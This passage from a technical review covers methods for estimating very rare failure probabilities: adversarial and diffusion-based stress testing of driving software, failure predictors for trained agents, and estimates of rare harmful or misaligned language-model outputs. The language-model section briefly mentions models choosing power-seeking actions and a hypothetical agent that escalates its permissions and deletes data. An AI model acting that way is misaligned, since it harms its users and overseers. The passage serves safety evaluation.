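Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024) took a different approach at Waymo, a robotaxi company, in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*. Their nominal model is a collection of 44,911 equally likely short segments of recorded driving. For each segment, the simulator starts from the recorded situation and generates 32 possible continuations, each with its own lowest time to collision. The segment counts as a failure if the 25th percentile of these 32 times is at most 0.43 seconds. They chose that threshold so that 1% of segments fail.

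A cheap version of the test uses 5 continuations instead of 32. It is noisier but costs less than a sixth as much, so a budget of 15 full tests could instead buy 96 cheap ones. The method decides how to spend the budget as follows:

1. Convert each segment into 12 numbers that summarise the road layout and the traffic, so that similar situations have similar numbers.
2. Test a few random segments, then fit a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that predicts the score of every untested segment and gives the uncertainty of each prediction.
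3. Calculate each segment's probability of failure, r, under the model. The quantity r(1 − r) is largest when the model can't tell whether the segment fails.
4. For every segment and both versions of the test, calculate how much a test would be expected to reduce the average of r(1 − r) over all segments. Divide by the cost and choose the best value.
5. When the budget runs out, draw segments for full testing with probability proportional to r^2.5, and weight the results to estimate the failure rate.

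A segment scores well in step 4 if its result would also provide a lot of information about many similar segments. The search therefore favours common situations whose results are still uncertain over strange ones that rarely occur. The weights in the last step keep the estimate unbiased even if the statistical model is wrong.

The search had a budget equal to 50 full tests, and the final step used about 2,250. Together they found 51% of the failing segments, compared with 5% for random selection and 39% for the same method without the low-compute tests. The relative error of the estimated failure rate was about 9%. The low-compute tests clearly helped to find failures but made no clear difference to the accuracy of the estimated rate.

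The paper reports a variance 15 times lower than Monte Carlo's, but its Monte Carlo baseline drew segments according to random scores, which adds variance. Choosing 2,250 segments with equal probability would have given a relative error of 21%. The paper's method had about one-fifth the variance of this equal-probability sampling.

The cross-entropy method found only 10% of the failing segments in the same comparison. The segments it chose were dangerous on average, but they came from only some of the failure regions. Sinha and colleagues call this a common pitfall of the method, and it would also explain the low estimates in the highway study.

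The two versions of the test differ only in how many continuations they use, so the version with fewer is noisy but adds no errors in physics or driver behaviour. A simpler simulator could differ systematically from a realistic one. *SimFusion* (2026), which also divides tests between low- and high-fidelity driving simulators, therefore begins by measuring how consistent their outcomes are for the same scenario.

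### How far these probabilities are from 10^-11

| Study | Event | Lowest probability or rate | Multiple of 10^-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Near-accident in a recorded segment | 10^-2 | 1 billion |
| Liu and colleagues | Crash per mile | 3 × 10^-3 | 300 million |
| Norden and colleagues | Time to collision below 0.1 s in a ten-second run | 10^-4 | 10 million |
| O'Kelly and colleagues | Time to collision below 0.14 s in a highway run | 1.2 × 10^-5 | 1.2 million |
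| Feng and colleagues, test tracks | Crash in one run | about 10^-6 | 100,000 |
| Feng and colleagues, simulation | Crash in 400 m | 1.6 × 10^-7 | 16,000 |

The Waymo approach could not estimate failure rates near 10^-11 with the data it used. If the nominal model is a list of 44,911 equally likely segments, the lowest nonzero failure rate it can represent is one in 44,911, or 2.2 × 10^-5. Representing a rate of 10^-11 would require at least 100 billion segments.

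Driving software may not need a crash probability as low as 10^-11 per 400 metres, which would make it nearly 50,000 times safer than the average US driver. Feng and colleagues put the average driver's crash rate at 1.9 × 10^-6 per mile, or about 4.7 × 10^-7 per 400 metres. Their simulations already measure probabilities lower than this, so the method can compare driving software with a human driver.

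## A commercial truck whose failures ordinary simulation did not find

Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, plans to launch self-driving trucks on long-haul routes in the United States in 2027, according to Torc's *The collaboration aims to advance autonomous trucking safety through cutting-edge AI research* (2025). The company also sponsors and co-writes safety research at Stanford University. In a joint study from July 2026, *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues tested the truck's planner, the software that chooses its path, and found collisions that 2,000 ordinary simulation runs had not produced.

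The planner generates long paths, chooses among them using a hierarchy of rules, refines the chosen path by numerical optimisation, and has separate safety overrides. Warner and colleagues treated it as a black box. In their test, another vehicle cuts into the lane ahead of the truck. The simulator adds a random error to that vehicle's position, as perceived by the truck, at every time step. A run fails if the truck hits the vehicle.

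### Sensor error as an upper limit

The errors are Gaussian with mean zero and independent from step to step. Their standard deviations grow with distance:

σ_x = 0.02x + 1 and σ_y = 0.00625y + 0.2

Here x and y are the distances to the other vehicle along and across the road. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side, the standard deviation is 2 metres along the road and about 22 centimetres across it.

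Real sensor errors have skewed distributions that are expensive to characterise and differ between sensor packages, so Warner and colleagues set the error distribution as a safety requirement, an upper limit on the errors a sensor may make, rather than measuring it. They argue that a sensor that meets the requirement should leave the truck at least as safe as it is in the simulation.

The test is hard for a simple driver model. In naive Monte Carlo runs, the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how drivers follow the car in front, collided 40.1% of the time, while Torc's planner had no collisions.

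### Diffusion-based failure sampling

Warner and colleagues searched for collisions with adaptive stress testing, using a neural network as the adversary, and with a newer method from Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*. The newer method relies on a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators. Training adds Gaussian noise to each example in many small steps,

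x_k ~ N(√(1 − β_k) x_(k−1), β_k I)

where β_k sets the amount of noise at step k. By the last step, almost nothing of the example remains. The network learns to reverse these steps, so it can turn fresh noise into new examples. Here, each example is a whole disturbance sequence. The method works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of sequences from the nominal model, simulate them, and record each run's distance to failure.
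2. Train the diffusion model on the sequences, with the distances as labels. Set a cutoff that only the least safe 30% to 50% of runs fall below.
3. Ask the model for new sequences with distances between failure and the cutoff, and simulate them to find their real distances.
4. Reset the cutoff in the same way, using the new runs.
5. Retrain the model on every sequence so far that falls below the cutoff, and repeat from step 3 until the cutoff reaches failure.

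The nominal model supplies only the first batch of sequences. After that, the method relies on the diffusion model to keep likely sequences more common than unlikely ones. The method has no acceptance rule like that of a Metropolis chain, so the diffusion model's errors can build up from round to round.

Delecki and colleagues tested the method on a two-variable formula and four simulators:

| Simulator | Random inputs per run | Failure probability | Naive runs used for reference | Runs used by the diffusion method |
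|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 100 | 2.1 × 10^-4 | 20 million | 50,000 |
| Car at an intersection | 96 | 2.0 × 10^-4 | 6 million | 100,000 |
| Lunar lander | 400 | 5.6 × 10^-7 | 2 billion | 100,000 |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 1,200 | 1.1 × 10^-4 | 10 million | 100,000 |

After training, more than 66% of the generated sequences caused failures, even for the lander and the F-16. Collecting a thousand lander failures this way takes roughly 101,500 runs, including training. The two billion naive runs took 520 days of computing.

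The diffusion method's failures also resembled the real ones more closely than those from adaptive stress testing or the cross-entropy method. Delecki and colleagues measured coverage, the share of real failures with a generated failure close by. The diffusion method scored higher than the two older methods on all five problems. The older methods scored below 0.5 on problems with several failure modes, such as the pendulum and the lander.

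The original method assumes that every run starts from the same state. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) removed this restriction for an intersection where two cars start at random positions and speeds. They trained a separate model for each direction the other car could come from, and the increase in collision rate over naive simulation varied widely by direction. For a car from the south, 707 million naive runs produced 1,028 collisions, while 21% of the diffusion model's sequences caused one, a rate about 147,000 times higher. For a car from the north, the rate rose only about sixfold, from 0.08% to 0.5%.

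### Collisions in the cut-in test

On the truck, both searches found collisions after 1,000 training runs each:

| Method | Runs after training | Share with a collision | Average log density of the errors | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | about 3% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

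None of the 2,000 runs ended in a collision, so by the 3/n rule, p is below about 0.0015 with 95% confidence under this error model. The runs took just over 26 hours, or 47 seconds each. At that speed, 10^11 runs would take one simulator about 150,000 years.

The 94.6% depends heavily on how Warner and colleagues set up the search. They first tried 15 combinations of settings in 4,500 additional runs, and the collision rate ranged from 3% to 100%. With the settings they chose, the agent lost at least 5,000 points of reward if a run ended without a collision, while it would have lost about 1,500 for the errors in a typical diffusion failure. The agent could therefore use very unlikely errors to ensure a collision.

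The diffusion method's low collision rate may partly reflect its short training on 500 naive runs and 500 of its own, compared with 50,000 to 100,000 runs in the original experiments. But its failures were far more plausible. The gap in average log density corresponds to a factor of about 10^599, although runs that end at different times are not strictly comparable.

Warner and colleagues describe the diffusion failures as about as likely as ordinary runs, but such failures can still be rare. The drone fails once in 100 billion runs, yet the log density of its most likely failure is only 22.5 below that of its most likely run. In a sequence of 1,000 Gaussian errors, the log density normally varies by about 22 from run to run, so a failure that rare would not stand out by its log density.

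### Unavoidable collisions and planner failures

The 300 diffusion runs included nine collisions. Warner and colleagues class four as unavoidable and attribute the other five to the planner. They call a collision unavoidable if preventing it would have required the truck to brake at more than 7 metres per second squared, which it cannot do. Ten other runs were near misses, with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds.

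On average, the required braking exceeded the truck's limit only 0.23 seconds before impact. The time to collision had fallen below 1.5 seconds about 2.24 seconds before impact. "Unavoidable" therefore describes only the last moments of a run, and earlier braking might have prevented some of the four collisions given that label. The planner also used false positions in all nine failures, so the five planner failures involved perception errors too.

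### Why there is no failure probability

Warner and colleagues did not estimate p. The diffusion model's 3% is at least 20 times the true collision rate, which is at most 0.0015, and it could be a billion times the true rate. The model reached collisions after learning from only 500 ordinary runs, which is weak evidence that collisions are not as rare as 10^-11.

Importance sampling could turn the generated failures into an estimate, but it needs the diffusion model's probability density for each sequence. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026) explicitly connect importance sampling and diffusion models in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*. They multiply a learned model's density by e^(βS), where the score S is higher for runs that look closer to failure and β sets how strongly those runs are favoured. For the drone, with S as the total drop in metres and β = 3,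 this gives exactly the 3-metre shift that needed only 770 runs.

The weights in this scheme correct back to the learned model, which Khandait and colleagues say need not represent the real system faithfully. That is acceptable for their aim of finding failures, but estimating p would also require the learned model to match the nominal one.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* describes another option, a method that estimates p from relatively few runs. On the truck simulator, even 50,000 runs would take about 27 days on one machine, or less on several.

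### Recurring patterns in the errors

A list of failing error sequences doesn't explain what they have in common. Warner and colleagues looked for shared patterns with principal component analysis. The method subtracts the average sequence μ, then finds the pattern v_1 along which the sequences differ most, the pattern v_2 that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each failing sequence is then approximately

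x ≈ μ + c_1 v_1 + ... + c_k v_k

where the coefficients c give the amount of each pattern.

They applied this to 300 failures from adaptive stress testing, sorted the resulting patterns into three groups and converted each group back into a full error sequence, which they call an "eigenfailure". When they ran the eigenfailures in the simulator, the truck collided in every scenario they tried. The largest values in the patterns came just before impact, which suggests that the truck is most sensitive to error then.

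According to Warner and colleagues, a collision in this scenario requires errors biased to the left. The errors therefore have to share a direction, as the drone's disturbances do. The adversary also pushed the perceived position to the right before the collision. Warner and colleagues consider this push unnecessary and attribute it to a weakness of reinforcement learning.

The lateral errors followed a consistent pattern across failures, while the first three principal components explained only 40% of the variation in the errors along the road. Warner and colleagues conclude that errors along the road affect the outcome more, but the drone's failures give reason to doubt this. They all involve a drop of about 15 metres, so the total drop hardly varies among them. Principal component analysis would therefore rank the shared descent last, with about 0.5% of the variance, even though it causes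 every failure. The descent would appear in the average μ instead. Similarly, the lateral errors would vary little if the truck's failures required a leftward lean.

If the drone had a ceiling as well as a floor, its descents and climbs would average out, and the same drift would become the first component, accounting for 92% of the variance. A tester should therefore look at the average sequence as well as the components. Adaptive stress testing tends to repeat one kind of failure, so the three groups may reflect the kinds of failure this method repeats more than the truck's most common failures.

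The patterns carried over to slightly different conditions. When Warner and colleagues moved the cut-in 5 metres closer or further away, the trained adversary caused a collision in all 100 runs of each version. They reported this check only for cut-ins.

### Errors that persist

The upper limit on sensor error restricts the size of the error at each step but not how long it lasts. Suppose the other vehicle is 50 metres ahead, where the model's errors are independent at each step and have a standard deviation of 2 metres. Suppose also that a sensor's error has a standard deviation of only 1 metre but stays the same for 20 steps. Averaged over those steps, the model's errors mostly cancel, leaving a standard deviation of 0.45 metres, while the sensor's remains 1 metre. The sensor's average error is about 6,000 times as likely as the model's to put the vehicle more than 2 metres too far ahead.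 A sensor could therefore meet the limit at every step and still be more dangerous than the simulation implies.

In FleetOwner's *Torc joins Stanford to make autonomous trucks safer* (2025), Jerry Lopez, a co-author of the truck study and Torc's senior director of safety assurance, lists obstructed cameras, fog, dust and rain as sources of error. These usually last much longer than one time step.

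Training data can also introduce a consistent error. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) found labels in driving datasets that misplaced vehicles by up to 2.5 metres. A lidar sweep takes about 100 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres. If a labeller fits a box to laser points from early in the sweep, the box is behind the car's position at the labelled time. In one example from a truck dataset, the points were from 35 milliseconds before the labelled time, in which a car at that speed travels about a metre. A perception system trained on such labels could learn the same offset, and testing it against them would not reveal the problem.

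*PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) builds some of this persistence into a perception error model, which imitates the mistakes of a car's sensors and software. The chance of detecting an object depends on whether the car detected it a moment earlier. The average position error differs between zones around the car, so an object that stays in one zone keeps the same average error. In a test with a jaywalking pedestrian, a car with a camera-only system came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of 500 runs, while a car with a lidar system never did. Both systems detected the pedestrian about equally often, but the camera system misjudged the pedestrian's position.

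Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, estimated a failure probability for a simulated car that follows another at 70 kilometres per hour and has to brake when the car in front stops. A perception error model learned from real traffic images simulates the detector's errors. The car never crashed in 10,000 naive runs. Importance sampling with a learned proposal gave a probability of 5.0 × 10^-15, averaged over ten repetitions, with a standard error of 3.8 × 10^-15. A cruder proposal caused crashes in 77% of runs, but its estimate was 33 orders of magnitude lower. Innes and Ramamoorthy had no reference value to check either estimate against.

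Their model predicts each detection from the current situation alone, so one miss does not make the next more likely. They show how much this could matter with a simpler example, in which a detector misses 1% of images and the car crashes if it misses 20 in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of 20 in a row is 0.01^20, or 10^-40. If each miss has a 90% chance of leading to another, while the overall rate stays at 1%, the probability is 0.01 × 0.9^19, or about 1.4 × 10^-3.

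## Trained agents and language models

The truck collided in simulation because of errors in the positions it perceived. A trained neural network can also fail without any sensor error, when it starts in a situation its training didn't prepare it for. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) studied such failures in two kinds of agent trained by reinforcement learning. One drives a simulated racing car and fails if it hits a wall. The other controls a humanoid body and fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres.

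The nominal model here is a distribution of starting conditions, either random track shapes or random standing poses. The tester can choose the start but can't see or control any randomness in the rest of the run. The typical humanoid agent trained for fewer than 300,000 runs and then failed once in 110,000 runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing one failure, a tester would therefore need more runs than the agent had in training.

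### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

Uesato and colleagues trained a second network, a failure predictor, to estimate the probability that an agent fails from a given start. The finished agent fails too rarely to provide examples, so they trained the predictor on runs recorded while the agent was still learning and failed far more often. The predictor also takes into account how far training had progressed and how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions.

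To find a failure, the tester draws 10,000 random poses (or 1,000 tracks), runs the agent only from the one that the predictor rates most dangerous, and repeats until the agent fails. To estimate p, the tester uses the predictor to build a proposal for importance sampling:

| Agent | Runs to find a failure, naive | Runs to find a failure, predictor | Runs to estimate p, naive | Runs to estimate p, predictor |
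|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The search figures are medians over five agents. The estimation figures are the numbers of runs needed to estimate p to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. For the humanoid, the predictor cut the expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler method, which replayed the poses that had caused failures in training, typically took about 10,000 runs to find a failure and found none for one of the five agents.

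The humanoid predictor makes finding a failure more than 3,000 times faster but estimation only 34 times faster. One reason is that an estimate has to cover every kind of failure. Another is the randomness the tester can't control. If f(x) is the probability of failure from start x, the best proposal is

q(x) ∝ √f(x) m(x)

If the start alone determined the outcome, f would always be 0 or 1, and this would be the failure distribution. But suppose one start in 1,000 is dangerous and the agent fails from those starts 1% of the time, so p is 10^-5. With a perfect predictor, every run would begin from a dangerous start, but 99% would still be safe. Estimating p with a 10% relative error would take about 10,000 runs, compared with 10 million for naive Monte Carlo.

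Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training. Naive testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank them against each other. The predictor helped select a version that was more than three times as reliable. Reliability did not improve steadily with training, so the last version was not necessarily the safest.

### When weaker agents mislead

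The method assumes that weaker versions of the agent fail from the same starting conditions as the finished one, only more often. The predictor doesn't have to match the finished agent's overall failure rate, because if it overestimates the risk of every starting condition by a factor of 100, the ranking stays the same and the factor cancels out of the estimate.

The method is unreliable if the finished agent fails in a way that earlier versions did not. For example, the humanoid might learn a recovery step that works from most poses but topples it from a few that earlier versions handled well. The predictor would rate those poses safe, the proposal would rarely sample them, and most estimates would be too low. Because the proposal uses the square root of the predicted failure probability, underestimating that probability for a pose by a factor of 10,000 relative to the others causes the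 pose to be undersampled by a factor of only 100.

This does not seem to have been a serious problem in the experiments, because the estimates agreed with reference values from 5 million naive runs for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. The driving agent had also trained on sharper turns than those in the test, so its predictor worked on tracks unlike most of its training data. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running naive Monte Carlo in parallel, which at most doubles the computation. This protects against a poor predictor only if failures are common enough to appear in those runs.

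They did not try the cross-entropy method or splitting, because they treated failure as a yes-or-no outcome. An obvious candidate for the humanoid's distance to failure is the minimum height of its head above 0.7 metres. This might still be a poor guide if the humanoid stays upright until just before it falls.

### Rare outputs for random inputs

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and scores every possible next token. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked how often a given token gets the highest score when the input is random. Their models always output the highest-scoring token, so all the randomness is in the input.

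The experiments used small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with one, two or four layers. The inputs came from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal strings and Spanish text fragments, with every token drawn independently. The target outputs had probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, measured with 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and distribution. An output with probability 10^-9 would occur only about four times in that many inputs, so its measured probability is uncertain by around 50%. Each estimation method could call the model only 65,536 times.

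Two of the methods use importance sampling. One calculates how much each possible token would raise the target's score at each position, then makes the helpful tokens more likely, treating the positions independently. The other runs a Metropolis chain over whole inputs, using the proposal

q(x) ∝ m(x) e^(M(x)/T)

where M(x) is the target's score and T controls how strongly high scores count. It can find combinations of tokens that work only together.

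Both methods require finding inputs that produce the target. Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes before its output. Their main version records the activations just before the final scores, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

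Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both did better than naive sampling. The position-by-position method was better on smaller models and the Metropolis chain on larger ones. Many estimates were zero, for which the error measure is undefined, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the known probabilities, which a tester who doesn't know p can't do.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reran the comparison with an error measure that can handle estimates of zero, which importance sampling often returned for the rarest targets. They also added multilevel splitting on the activations, measuring the distance to failure as the gap between the target's score and the highest other score. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, splitting beat all the older methods on two of the three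 models and tied with extrapolation on the third. Extrapolation tends to overestimate, so it did better than splitting when underestimates counted much more.

Here, splitting samples from a distribution fitted to the activations rather than from real inputs, and a poor fit in the tails caused some severe underestimates on hexadecimal strings.

Wu and Hilton give a theoretical reason to keep working on extrapolation. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code designed to be impossible to reverse in practice. Importance sampling would return zero for a chosen code because nobody could find an input that produces it. But treating the code as random gives a good estimate of its probability, about 2^-256. Whether a similar shortcut works for a trained network's failures depends on how close to random the relevant parts of its computation are.

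### Rare responses to one prompt

Deployed language models usually draw each token at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless response many times and then a harmful one. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a response with a probability of 10^-11 per message would appear about once every 40 days.

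Their method applies a form of splitting to partly written responses. At regular checkpoints it sorts the responses into groups, continues about the same number from each group, and adjusts their weights to keep the estimate unbiased. Early in a response, the score that defines the failure, such as a toxicity rating, is a weak predictor of how the text will end, so it is a poor way to group responses at that stage, even though it is the obvious one.

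In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story with a probability of about 1.2 × 10^-5. Grouping by toxicity score alone needed about 2.6 times as many samples as naive sampling. Grouping the early text by the model's activations and switching to the toxicity score later needed about half as many as naive sampling, a small gain compared with those for physical systems. The method also worked on an 8-billion-parameter model, but the harmful responses there had probabilities between 0.25% and 4%, which naive sampling can measure easily.

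*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) explains why a good measure of distance to failure is hard to find for text. The ideal measure would be the probability that the current text ends in failure, but computing it requires summing over every possible continuation. Before the first token, this probability equals p, the failure probability the tester is trying to estimate.

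One approach uses importance sampling with a fine-tuned copy of the language model as the proposal distribution. Training rewards the copy for giving more probability to tokens associated with the failure and penalises it for departing from the original model. The penalty gets stronger if the importance weights become too uneven.

Most of their tests measure the probability that a chosen token appears anywhere in a response of 10 to 50 tokens. This has an accurate reference value even at 10^-9, because

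p = E[Σ P(token at step t | text so far)]

where the sum covers the steps before the token first appears. Every response contributes to the average, including those that never contain the token. For the rarest tokens in 50-token responses from GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the reference value had a relative error of 0.74%.

For 50-token responses and probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7, the method needed about 1,100 responses to get within a factor of ten of p in 95% of repetitions, while naive sampling needed 92 million. With training of the proposal included, the method was about 950 times more efficient.

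The advantage was smaller for more complicated events. When three words all had to appear, in any order (p = 3.7 × 10^-6), the method was only 11 times more efficient with training included. The method has to cover every order, and the importance weights become harder to control.

Training also needs a signal that leads toward the failure. This is easy for a single token, since the model computes the token's probability at every step. For an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest using the probability of a delete command. If the agent could also destroy the data by overwriting it, the proposal might give that route too little probability, and the estimate would be too low.

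### Forecasting from the riskiest queries in a test

In deployment, the queries vary as well as the responses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour, on a small test set. They then forecast the highest elicitation probability among many more queries.

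The forecast uses extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big random samples. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. If the tail has the shape of a Gumbel distribution, one of the three standard types, then for large n

−ln Q(n) = C n^(−k)

Jones and colleagues convert the elicitation probabilities Q of the ten riskiest queries to −ln(−ln Q), then fit a straight line to the results to estimate C and k.

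For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^-6 and one in 1,000 has one above 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula predicts that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. One query in 10,000 would then have a probability above about 0.002, and one in 100,000 would have one above about 0.017. Even if a test of 1,000 queries produced no harmful responses, the formula would predict that a deployment of 100,000 queries includes one that gets a harmful response about once in 60 attempts.

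Measuring an elicitation probability of 10^-6 by sampling would be slow. In most of the experiments, the behaviour was therefore producing one specific harmful sentence, whose probability can be computed directly from the model's token probabilities.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their settings, which included test sets as small as 100 queries, 72% were within a factor of ten and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

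The tail fit's forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the converted scores, was too low 72% of the time and had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The tail fit had a larger advantage in forecasting how many developer instructions would make a model choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. It was typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the normal fit.

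The forecasts rely on ten queries, so they are sensitive to which queries are in the test. With ten values, the slope of the line is uncertain by roughly a third. That alone would put the 0.017 in the example anywhere between about 0.005 and 0.04. The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but real attackers adapt to the model. The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude.

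### How these cases differ from the physical ones

| Case | Nominal model | Distance to failure | How failure develops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting drone | Assumed gusts | Height above the limit | Gradually, over all five steps |
| Humanoid agent | Random standing poses | Head height, which the study did not use | From a bad start and later randomness |
| Top-scoring token | Random input tokens | Gap between scores | In a single step |
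| Token in a response | The language model itself | No exact measure | Often in a single draw |
| Harmful answers in deployment | Users' queries | Elicitation probability | Mostly from the riskiest queries |

For responses to a fixed prompt, a tester knows the nominal model exactly, because the language model calculates the probability of every token it draws. These probabilities depend on all the earlier text, so they include any correlation between steps. The tester can't get this correlation wrong, as they could with the drone's gusts. The remaining uncertainty is in the prompts and, for an agent that uses tools, in what the tools return.

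A language model can fail in a single unlikely draw, by producing a forbidden token, whereas the drone's failures build up gradually. Over longer runs, an agent's output becomes part of its later input, so an early misunderstanding can affect every later step, much as a persistent gust keeps affecting the drone.

Such a build-up may be hard to see in long agent runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes failures in which every step looks reasonable by itself and the run is still scored as solved. The function f, which records whether a run failed, would be wrong for these runs if it relied on the score.

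*Last Step Matters* (2026) studied agents that research a question over many steps and found that an agent's early uncertainty does not predict failure. In correct runs, confidence at the last step was 15 percentage points higher than the average over the first 70% of the run. In incorrect runs, it was 6 points lower. Until a run was nearly over, confidence would therefore be of little use for choosing which runs to split. The failures studied were ordinary wrong answers, though, and rarer failures might give earlier signs. The tests by Yang and colleagues reach probabilities of 10^-9, but only for responses of up to 50 tokens, far shorter than a typical agent run.

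## When an estimate near 10^-11 can be believed

The error bar on a simulated failure probability covers only the randomness of the runs. It doesn't include errors in the nominal model of the real disturbances, or important ways to fail that the method missed. Near 10^-11, either can make the estimate wrong by far more than the statistical error.

### A 10% error in the size of the gusts

The exact formula for the drifting drone shows the effect of misjudging the gusts. If each step has a standard deviation of σ metres,

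p(σ) = 1 − Φ(15 / (σ√5))

Raising σ from 1 to 1.1 puts the limit 6.10 standard deviations away instead of 6.71 and makes p about 54 times higher. Nearly all of the increase comes from the exponent, which drops from 22.5 to 22.5/1.1², or 18.6.

| Standard deviation of each step | Failure probability p | Relative to 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m | 4.5 × 10^-14 | 1/217 |
| 0.95 m | 8.3 × 10^-13 | 1/12 |
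| 1 m | 9.9 × 10^-12 | 1 |
| 1.01 m | 1.5 × 10^-11 | 1.6 |
| 1.05 m | 8.4 × 10^-11 | 8.5 |
| 1.1 m | 5.4 × 10^-10 | 54 |
| 1.2 m | 1.1 × 10^-8 | 1,150 |

The same 10% error would multiply a failure probability of 10^-3 by only 2.5. A small fractional change in σ changes ln p by roughly z² times that fraction, where z is the number of standard deviations to the limit. z² is 45 for the drone and about 10 when p is 10^-3.

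The statistical errors are small compared with the model errors. The Markov chain method of Lipkis and Agogino gave a 95% interval that extended a factor of 3.1 either way, and an error of about 2.5% in σ would change p by the same factor. Importance sampling reached a 10% error in 770 runs, equivalent to an error of 0.2% in σ. Model errors can also compound. A correlation of 0.1 between neighbouring gusts raises p by a factor of 30, and if the gusts are also 10% larger, p rises by a factor of about 900.

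Measuring σ well enough need not be hard. The relative standard error of an estimated standard deviation is about 1/√(2n), so 3,100 independent one-second steps, less than an hour of recording, determine σ to within 2.5% with 95% confidence. Reducing the error in p to 10% takes about 29 hours of recording. Both figures assume that the gusts are Gaussian and that the drone will fly in the same weather as in the recording.

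An engineer who is unsure of σ should average p over the possible values of σ rather than use only the best guess. If the estimate is 1 metre with a standard error of 10%, the average is 1.4 × 10^-9, about 140 times the value at the best guess, because the few cases with much larger gusts dominate it.

Hazards missing from the model are harder to deal with. If something nobody modelled, such as a bird strike, brought down one flight in 100 billion, it would double the drone's failure probability. Ruling it out by observation would take 3 × 10^11 flights without a failure, or about 48,000 years of five-second flights. An estimate near 10^-11 can therefore describe the risk from the hazards in the model, but it can't show that the model includes every hazard.

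Checking how sensitive the estimate is to known inputs takes little computation. With importance sampling, a tester can keep the failing runs and replace m(x) in their weights with the new density, provided the old proposal still covers the likely failures. *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Extremely Rare Accidents in Complex Systems* (Romani de Oliveira and Musiak, 2018) does something similar without random sampling. Its algorithm divides the range of inputs into boxes, simulates the centre of each box, and adds up the probabilities of the boxes that end in an accident. If the input distributions change, only the boxes' probabilities need recalculating.

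An extremely small calculated probability can mean very little, as Romani de Oliveira and Musiak's first example shows. An airliner with a faulty altimeter descends between two mountains, and the calculated collision probability is 3.24 × 10^-46. A collision requires an altitude error of about 1,400 feet, which is 14 standard deviations under the assumed Gaussian distribution. If the standard deviation were 110 feet instead of 100, the probability would be more than ten million times higher. The inputs are illustrative, but no amount of real data could justify assuming a Gaussian tail that far out.

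### How a missed failure mode stays hidden

Suppose the drone also fails if it rises more than 13 metres. Such a rise is far more likely than a 15-metre drop, so the true failure probability becomes 3.1 × 10^-9. A tester who has found only the descent failure and adds 3 metres of drop to every step will still get an estimate of about 10^-11, with an error bar of 10% after 770 runs, even though that estimate is about 300 times too low.

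The sample contains no sign of the missing mode, as with the landing proposal that covered only one side of the runway. Only about one in 10^35 runs drawn from the current proposal would rise 13 metres.

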